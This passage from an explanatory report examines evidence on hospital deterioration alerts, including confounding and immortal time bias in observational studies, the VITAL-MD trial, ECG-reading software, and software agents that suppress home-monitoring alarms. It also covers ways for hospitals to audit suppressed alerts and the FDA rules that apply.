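| Inha | Alerts acted on / not acted on | 1.70% / 2.74% |
| Pusan | Alerts acted on / not acted on | 38.2% / 1.8% |
| Three smaller hospitals | After the software / before it | 1.05% / 1.26% |

At Inha, patients whose alerts led to action died less often than those whose alerts did not, but at Pusan they died about 21 times as often. (The Pusan figures in the table come from the paper's results; its abstract gives 34.8% and 9.7%.) The Inha comparison doesn't prove that responding to alerts saved patients, just as the Pusan comparison doesn't prove that responding killed them.

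### Why answered alerts can't be compared with unanswered ones

Staff choose which alerts to act on for reasons related to the patient's likely outcome. Pusan's doctors acted mostly on the patients who looked sickest. They also counted decisions to forgo life-sustaining treatment as action, and 65.5% of the patients with such decisions died. Of the other 295 patients doctors acted on, 60 (20%) died, compared with 1.8% of those they only observed.

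The Pusan figures are more useful as a check on doctors' judgement. Doctors took action for 187 of the 193 flagged patients who died. This suggests that ward doctors can often tell which alerts matter, perhaps because they have information the software lacks, such as whether the patient is frail or can walk. But Jang and colleagues had no precise times for what followed each alert, so they can't show whether the doctors acted early enough.

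At Inha, differences between the groups may instead have made responding to alerts look more effective than it was. Many patients in the group without a response were admitted when the rapid response team was off duty and fewer staff were available. These patients were also older on average and had worse scores at admission. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, admission score and day of the week, but had no data on other illnesses. The adjusted risk of cardiac arrest was 46% lower when staff acted (confidence interval 12% to 80%), based on only 15 arrests in one group and 31 in the other.

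Timing can create an apparent benefit even when staff choose patients at random. Suppose 1,000 patients have an alert, and staff randomly choose 500 of them to visit 12 hours later. The visits have no effect, and ten patients in each group have a cardiac arrest, spread evenly over the 24 hours after the alert. Five of the patients due for a visit therefore have their arrest before anyone comes. If the researchers count those five alerts as unanswered, the answered group has five arrests among 495 patients (1.0%) and the unanswered group has 15 among 505 (3.0%), so the visits appear to cut the arrest rate by two-thirds.

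Researchers call this immortal time bias, because patients count as having had a response only if they stayed well until it came. It clearly affects the survival curves at Inha, which start at the response for patients whose alerts led to action but at the alert for everyone else. It may also affect the main result if staff had no chance to respond before some of the early arrests.

Park and colleagues also report that adverse outcomes were ten times as common when staff acted 20 to 24 hours after the alert as when they acted within four hours. Delay may well be dangerous, but in some of the late cases staff probably acted because a patient who had seemed well had visibly become worse.

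### What the before-and-after study adds

The study of the three smaller hospitals avoids this problem by including patients whether or not anyone acted on their alerts. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the ward were 21% less common with the software, and deaths 15% less common. But Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that anything else that happens at the same time can distort a before-and-after comparison. In the three-hospital study, the doctors' dispute overlapped with nearly all of one hospital's period with the software, and the main analysis did not adjust for the calendar year. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still significantly lower, but the reduction in arrests was no longer statistically significant.

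The number of alerts is another reason for doubt. A 15% reduction amounts to about 170 fewer deaths after the software arrived, but the study reports only 1,240 admissions with an alert in that period. If the software worked only through its alerts, it would have had to save about 14 of every 100 flagged patients. Escobar's estimate for Kaiser, which had remote reviewers and dedicated responders, is about four per 100. The comparison is rough because staff could also see scores below the alert threshold, and the count may leave out alerts without a recorded response. Even so, other changes probably contributed to the fall in deaths.

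The fall in cardiac arrests is also less reassuring than it seems, because it was entirely in arrests from which patients recovered well. Arrests that ended in death or serious brain damage happened in about nine of every 10,000 admissions both before and after. Kim and colleagues suggest that the software helped staff prevent the more reversible emergencies, leaving the most severe. This is possible, but it would mean that the patients who avoided an arrest were mostly those with the best chance of surviving one.

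The hospitals did not record whether anyone acknowledged or followed the alerts, so none of this shows how well staff responded. Patients got critical care about 16 hours sooner after an alert, and stronger antibiotics about 2.6 hours sooner, but both differences could have been due to chance.

### What VITAL-MD should settle

VITAL-MD is a randomised trial of DeepCARS at four South Korean hospitals. It has a stepped-wedge design, in which the hospitals switch from usual care to DeepCARS one at a time over a year. Kaiser also staggered its start, but in VITAL-MD an independent statistician drew the whole order at random.

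Before a hospital switches, the software calculates scores that clinicians can't see, so the researchers can identify patients who would have set off an alert and compare them with patients who set one off after the switch. The main analysis will include all these patients, whether or not staff responded, except those whose stay overlapped the switch. This keeps staff's choices about which alerts to answer from skewing the comparison. If answering alerts saves lives, the benefit should show up in the flagged patients as a group, even though some of their alerts went unanswered.

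To keep the workload steady, each hospital in the trial set its threshold so that DeepCARS would produce about as many alerts as the hospital's existing system. A better result would then suggest that the alerts identified at-risk patients more accurately, rather than that staff responded to more patients.

The hospitals in VITAL-MD finished recruiting on 31 March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. Those results may not be conclusive. The planners aimed for 7,002 flagged patients and assumed that 6.7% of them would have a cardiac arrest on the ward under usual care. At Inha in 2023, only 2.07% of patients whose alerts led to no action had one. If the true rate in VITAL-MD is also about 2%, detecting the hoped-for 40% reduction would take more than three times as many patients.

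Inha is also one of the four hospitals, although the protocol required sites with no previous use of DeepCARS. Its staff can't see the scores during the usual-care period, but what they learned in 2023 may affect how they work. VUNO employees helped write the protocol, and the company hosts the trial's database. As a safeguard, independent statisticians will analyse the results, and VUNO staff can't see the outcome data until the researchers have finalised the database.

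A clear benefit in the trial would show that a hospital can improve outcomes by sending better alerts to existing staff. The trial cannot test whether adding a remote nurse would improve outcomes further, because none of its hospitals has one.

### Smaller design choices

Hospitals can also change how alerts work after the software flags a patient. Few of these changes have been tested on deterioration alerts, and most of the tests used old records instead of measuring how staff responded.

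Tiers of urgency are common, as in CONCERN and the Bengaluru sensor system, but the Bengaluru study did not measure whether nurses responded faster to the top tier. Results from Pusan hint that staff distinguish between high and very high scores. Doctors there had about 3.5 times the odds of acting when the score was 94 or more than when it was from 91 to 93, though they may have been responding to the patient's condition rather than the score.

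Silencing repeated alerts reduces their number, but its effect depends on how long the silence lasts. Duke's newer model gets fresh data every 20 minutes, according to DIHI, but stays silent for six hours after paging about a patient. DeepCARS in VITAL-MD does not repeat an alert on the same calendar day. If Mr Hale set off an alert at 2:16 a.m. and someone dismissed it, he could not set off another until midnight, almost 22 hours later, whereas a patient flagged at 11:50 p.m. could set one off again after ten minutes. Staff can still see the score, but they have to look for it. In the closest test, Tuttle and colleagues' analysis of sepsis alerts, an eight-hour silence hid many of the alerts nearest the onset. A safer rule would allow a new alert whenever the score rises substantially, as Bengaluru's system does when a patient reaches a higher tier.

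Hospitals can remove alerts that staff rarely need to act on. Higher alarm limits would have done this in Arizona, and Duke did it by replacing its early warning score with a new model after checking the model's predictions throughout 2024. Neither example shows that patients did better. Before removing a type of alert, a hospital should find out how many patients deteriorated after such an alert and whether anything else would have flagged them.

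An acknowledgement timer sends the alert to a second person if the first doesn't accept it within a set time. CONCERN did not use a timer, and DeepCARS did not require any response, so their results don't show whether timers work. UCHealth's related rule on repeated warning signs hasn't had a controlled test either. Pusan's method of texting the doctor and the nursing station together avoids waiting for a timer to run out, but each may assume the other is dealing with the alert. A timer makes it clearer who should respond, provided that it follows the closed-loop rule described earlier and stops only when someone agrees to see the patient.

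Some hospitals might require staff to give a reason for dismissing an alert, which would help them check dismissals later but would take time. In the earlier example with the low threshold, 118 alerts concerned patients who would not deteriorate. At 15 seconds each, giving reasons for dismissing them would take about half an hour, and staff in a hurry may choose the first reason on the list. VITAL-MD uses a standard list of reasons for acting on an alert, such as sepsis or low blood pressure. A similar list for dismissals would make it easier to see which reasons tend to be wrong, but its effect on deterioration alerts appears to be untested.

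Planned breaks and test alerts also seem to be untested for this purpose. The case for them comes from laboratory studies of attention and from airport security. Breaks would probably help a remote nurse more than a bedside nurse, who already moves between tasks and may have nobody to cover her patients. Test alerts also suit remote nurses better, because a remote nurse can review a fictitious record in a few minutes, whereas a test alert on the ward could take a bedside nurse away from a patient who needs her.

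## Letting software do the first review

In the arrangements described so far, every alert the software sends reaches a person, even if she then dismisses it. Some hospitals and developers now let software check alarms or alerts first, and a person sees only those it passes on. This could relieve a nurse who gets far too many, but nobody may notice when the software wrongly withholds one.

### Sorting, suppressing and replacing the watcher

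Software can take over the first review to different degrees. It can only sort the queue, as Cleveland Clinic's does when it turns a patient's tile red. Mr Hale's alert may then wait an hour at the bottom of the list, but a nurse who has time can still open it.

The software can also suppress alerts, so they never appear on the list. The remote nurse is still at her desk, but she doesn't know that Mr Hale's pulse triggered one.

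A hospital can go further and remove the remote watcher. The remaining alarms then go straight to a bedside nurse or doctor, and no one is assigned to look at anything else.

The same program can work in all of these ways, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether a hospital is using it safely. A false alarm marked as urgent wastes a few minutes however the software is used. The response to a real emergency marked as harmless is delayed if the software only sorts alerts, but the emergency may go unseen if the software suppresses them.

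### DeepRhythmAI and 14,606 heart recordings

The strongest evidence for letting software read first comes from outpatients who wore a portable heart recorder. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues tested a program called DeepRhythmAI on raw recordings from 14,606 American patients from 2016 to 2019 (*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, 2025). The recordings lasted 14 days on average, and technicians had already analysed them as part of normal care, with help from an older algorithm.

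They then took about 5,200 short strips in which the software, the technicians or both had marked a heart rhythm. Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled each strip beat by beat without knowing what the software or technicians had marked. About 2,200 of the strips were for critical arrhythmias, the dangerous or medically important rhythms in the table. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of findings that a panel confirmed.

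| Critical arrhythmia | Software: sensitivity | Technicians: sensitivity | Software: PPV | Technicians: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythm from the upper heart, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
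| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Average | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The software missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. The technicians were about eight times as likely as the software to miss something in recordings of one or two days, and 18 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. This fits the idea that people lose track when they have too much to read, though the older algorithm the technicians used may also have missed events.

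However, the software produced 12 false findings per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 5 for the technicians. Over a 14-day recording, that is one false finding for every six patients instead of one for every 14. For every 1,000 patients, the software would find about 41 whom the technicians missed and produce about 100 extra false findings, or between two and three for each extra patient found. That is a good trade-off for a doctor who reads reports in an office.

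Some of the study's authors worked for Medicalgorithmics, the Polish company that makes both the software and the recorder, although the study's steering group met without them. Johnson and colleagues also couldn't count arrhythmias that both readers missed, so the true sensitivity of both may be lower.

### Why a ward is harder

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the software could safely replace technicians for this kind of recording. They did not test it on a ward, and no patient's care depended on its answers.

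The biggest difference is what counts as a miss. In the study, a reader missed an arrhythmia only if it overlooked every episode in the recording. If a patient had ten runs of ventricular tachycardia in two weeks and the software found only the last one, that still counted as a detection, which is reasonable for diagnosis. On a ward, the nurse needs to know about the first run within a minute or so, and an alert at the tenth may come too late.

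The software also had the complete recording, and part of the software classifies each beat using a wide stretch of the trace, including later beats. A live system has to either wait for those later beats or decide without them. Johnson and colleagues say the software could report in near real time, but they didn't measure its accuracy or speed under those conditions. Their list of critical arrhythmias also doesn't include ventricular fibrillation, the emergency in Segall's laboratory trial.

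False alarms would probably also be more of a problem on a ward. At the study's rate, 30 monitored patients would produce one false critical finding about every three days, too few to bother a nurse. But the researchers took at most one strip per patient from each reader for each type of arrhythmia, so a loose electrode that produced 20 false pauses would apparently have counted once, while on a ward all 20 could set off alarms. Nearly three-quarters of the software's findings of ventricular tachycardia were wrong, and a bedside nurse should respond to that alarm immediately.

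This comparison left out some of a ward technician's work. She also telephones the nurse, and asks someone to reattach an electrode when the trace disappears. Software can correctly label the same stretch of trace as unreadable, but the patient is unmonitored until somebody goes to the bed.

### Cameras that cue the person watching

Video monitoring for falls also lets software do the first review, but in a milder form. In the Singapore General Hospital pilot, image recognition software alerts the remote nurse when a patient leaves a set range, and a nurse still decides what to do. The pilot used the software with real patients.

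The protection a nurse adds depends on what she can see between alerts. If her screen always shows every room, she may notice a man quietly working his drip loose without triggering an alert. She can't notice this if the software shows her a room only when it raises an alert.

A pilot alone can't show whether the cues prevent falls. Researchers would need to compare wards where nurses watch video with the cues to wards where they watch without them. Such a trial has to be large because falls are fairly rare. If patients fall three times per 1,000 patient-days, a trial would need roughly 74,000 patient-days in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction. A full 30-bed ward would take almost seven years to reach that number.

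### Software agents that suppress home-monitoring alerts

Suppressing alerts is most tempting in home monitoring, where a loose finger clip or a walk upstairs can look like an emergency. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a system that would sit between a home-monitoring service and its clinicians. It gathers the patient's readings, medical record and self-reports, and labels each item with its source. When a reading crosses a limit, the system passes the case to one or more of six software agents, each looking for a particular harmless explanation, such as a badly placed probe, exercise or sleep. A final component combines their answers and either suppresses the alert or sends it on.

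The system has not yet been tested on live patients. Misro and colleagues wrote 98 false-alarm scenarios based on published studies and patterns in real monitoring data, generated artificial readings from them, and ran these through the system. It suppressed 82 of the 98 false alarms (84%) and let the other 16 through. It did best when an alarm had a single explanation, suppressing all 23 caused by simple probe problems. When a probe problem coincided with signs of a medical condition, it let all three alarms through. The researchers count these as failures, but a cautious designer might want the system to let such alarms through.

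All 98 scenarios were false alarms, so a program that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. The study measured how often the system silenced a false alert, passed one on or couldn't decide. It didn't measure how often the system would silence a true alert, which is what a hospital most needs to know. Misro and colleagues say the simulation shows that the design is feasible, not that it works in practice, and they plan a further test on 200 selected cases from the National Health Service.

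One of the published rules could suppress a true alert. For a patient with documented chronic lung disease, the system treats an oxygen saturation of 86% or more as acceptable, while for other patients anything below 94% calls for a closer look. This rule would have spared Cornwall's staff some frightening mornings. But the UCHealth patient whose nurse found an abnormal heartbeat had a reading of 86%. If his record had listed chronic lung disease, his oxygen level alone would not have justified an alert under this rule.

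The labels are meant to stop a language model's guesses from suppressing a real event. They show where information came from, but not whether it is right. An old diagnosis may be wrong, and a patient who says he has just climbed the stairs may also be having a heart attack. The published code leaves out most of the rules, so outsiders can't check them. Two of the three authors work for YouDiagnose, which developed the system.

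### Mercy Health-Springfield

In November 2026, Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio announced a plan to phase out dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients remotely (Wilkins, 2026, *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*). The hospital told the Springfield News-Sun, which broke the story, that it was upgrading its monitoring technology to "bring critical information closer to the bedside" and support more direct and responsive care.

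A technician who has to telephone the ward can end up on hold, as happened in the case that Sandau and Funk describe. Sending the alarm directly to the nurse's phone avoids that call. But technicians do more than relay alarms. The duties in Mercy Health's *Telemetry Tech* job posting for Springfield include interpreting the monitors, reporting changes from a patient's baseline rhythm, and documenting them. A slow change from the baseline may matter well before it sets off an alarm.

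Wilkins describes the new technology as AI, but in its quoted statements the hospital doesn't use that word or explain whether anything will filter the alarms. UCHealth's technicians handle roughly 42 alarms per patient per day. At that rate, a bedside nurse who received every alarm for five patients would get one on her phone about every seven minutes. If software removed most of them first, she would be interrupted less often, but her patients' safety would depend on which alarms it removed.

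The Service Employees International Union's District 1199 told the local television station WDTN that it was meeting administrators to "determine next steps" for the affected workers. A resident whose mother was having surgery at the hospital was angrier, writing under the station's Facebook post that the change would put more work on the nurses, several of whom she had spoken to that day. Wilkins also raises concerns about alarm fatigue, cyberattacks, internet outages and staff trusting the system too much. These are predictions, since the change has not happened yet, and one resident's comment doesn't show what the hospital's nurses think as a group. It is still right to ask whether nurses will have more work, because the hospital's stated reason for the change is that information will reach them directly.

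### What the remaining nurse gains and loses

Suppressing some alerts may help because a nurse may respond better when a larger share of her alerts are real. In the earlier hypothetical hospital with the low threshold, the software sent 134 alerts, of which 16 were true. Suppose the nurse acts on only 12 of the 16 because she is tired of false alerts. The hospital then adds a filter that removes 94 of the 118 false alerts and, by mistake, one of the true ones. She now gets 39 alerts, of which 15 (38%) are true. If she acts on 14 of these, two more patients get help than before, even though the filter removed a true alert.

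So suppression can help patients overall without being perfect. In this example, it helps only if the nurse acts on more than 12 of the 15 true alerts, or 80%, compared with 75% before. None of the studies in this section measured whether nurses improve that much. The video studies in Philadelphia make that improvement plausible, but they did not test a filter.

A patient whose alert the filter hides is also worse off than one whose alert a nurse dismisses. The nurse may reconsider a dismissed alert, or another nurse may open it later, but nobody can reconsider an alert that never appeared. A bedside nurse who assumes that no alert means the patient is stable may check the patient less often.

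Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. One nurse may attribute Mr Hale's fast pulse to pain, but the nurse on the next shift may not. A filter that attributes a pulse of 112 after surgery to pain will do so for every similar patient on every shift until somebody finds the error. The one advantage is that the filter's error, once found, may be easier to correct than a person's habit.

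### Finding the alerts that nobody saw

A hospital can find wrongly suppressed alerts only if the software keeps every suppressed alert, with the readings and the reason for suppression. Someone can then review a random sample, but it has to be large. If a reviewer checks 300 suppressed alerts and none is true, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all suppressed alerts are true. But if the filter suppresses 1,000 alerts a day, 1% is still ten true alerts a day. Lowering that limit to one a day takes 3,000 reviews with no true alerts found, or 100 hours of work at two minutes each.

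Reviewers should get suppressed alerts mixed with ones the software passed on, without knowing which are which, so that they don't come to expect every alert to be false. When the hospital checks its records of cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care transfers for patients the software never flagged, it should also look for alerts the filter suppressed in the day before each event. This finds serious errors with much less reading.

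Before relying on a filter, a hospital can run it in parallel, with the software making its decisions silently while people continue to see every alarm. The watchers shouldn't see its decisions, or they will look harder at whatever it flags. If a group of wards has two real emergencies a week, collecting 100 would take about a year. Even then, a filter that passed on 98 of them could have a true sensitivity as low as 93%. Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their results if they use the same software version and settings.

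Hospitals need a separate plan for outages, because a failed system may send no alerts, and staff could mistake that for a ward full of healthy patients. The software should send a regular signal that it is working, and an alarm should sound on the ward if that signal stops. Staff would also have to take over the monitoring. With 320 monitored patients and 40 per watcher, a hospital would need eight people who can read heart rhythms, at short notice and perhaps at night. A hospital that has dismissed its technicians will have to take these eight from the wards, and after a few years fewer of its nurses may have had recent practice.

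### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses the signal from a heart monitor as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, but not software that processes such signals. A program that reads only the patient's record may be exempt if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition is hard to meet when the program suppresses an alert, because the clinician doesn't know there is anything to review.

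FDA regulations put arrhythmia detectors and alarms in the middle of three risk classes. The maker usually has to show that a new product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, which seldom requires a trial showing that patients do better. Clearance applies to the use the maker states, so a hospital that plans to remove its technicians should check whether that use assumes a person is still watching. The FDA can also approve a plan for future software changes in advance, so a hospital may need to repeat its checks after an update even though the product's name is the same.

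Since February 2026, makers have had to follow quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485, which cover how they design their products and handle complaints. They must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, normally within ten working days. But someone has to suspect the device first. If the filter hides an alert about Mr Hale and he dies of an infection the next day, his death may look like a complication of bowel surgery. The FDA's rules don't generally require the hospital to search its suppressed alerts for patients like him, so the hospital has to choose to do it.
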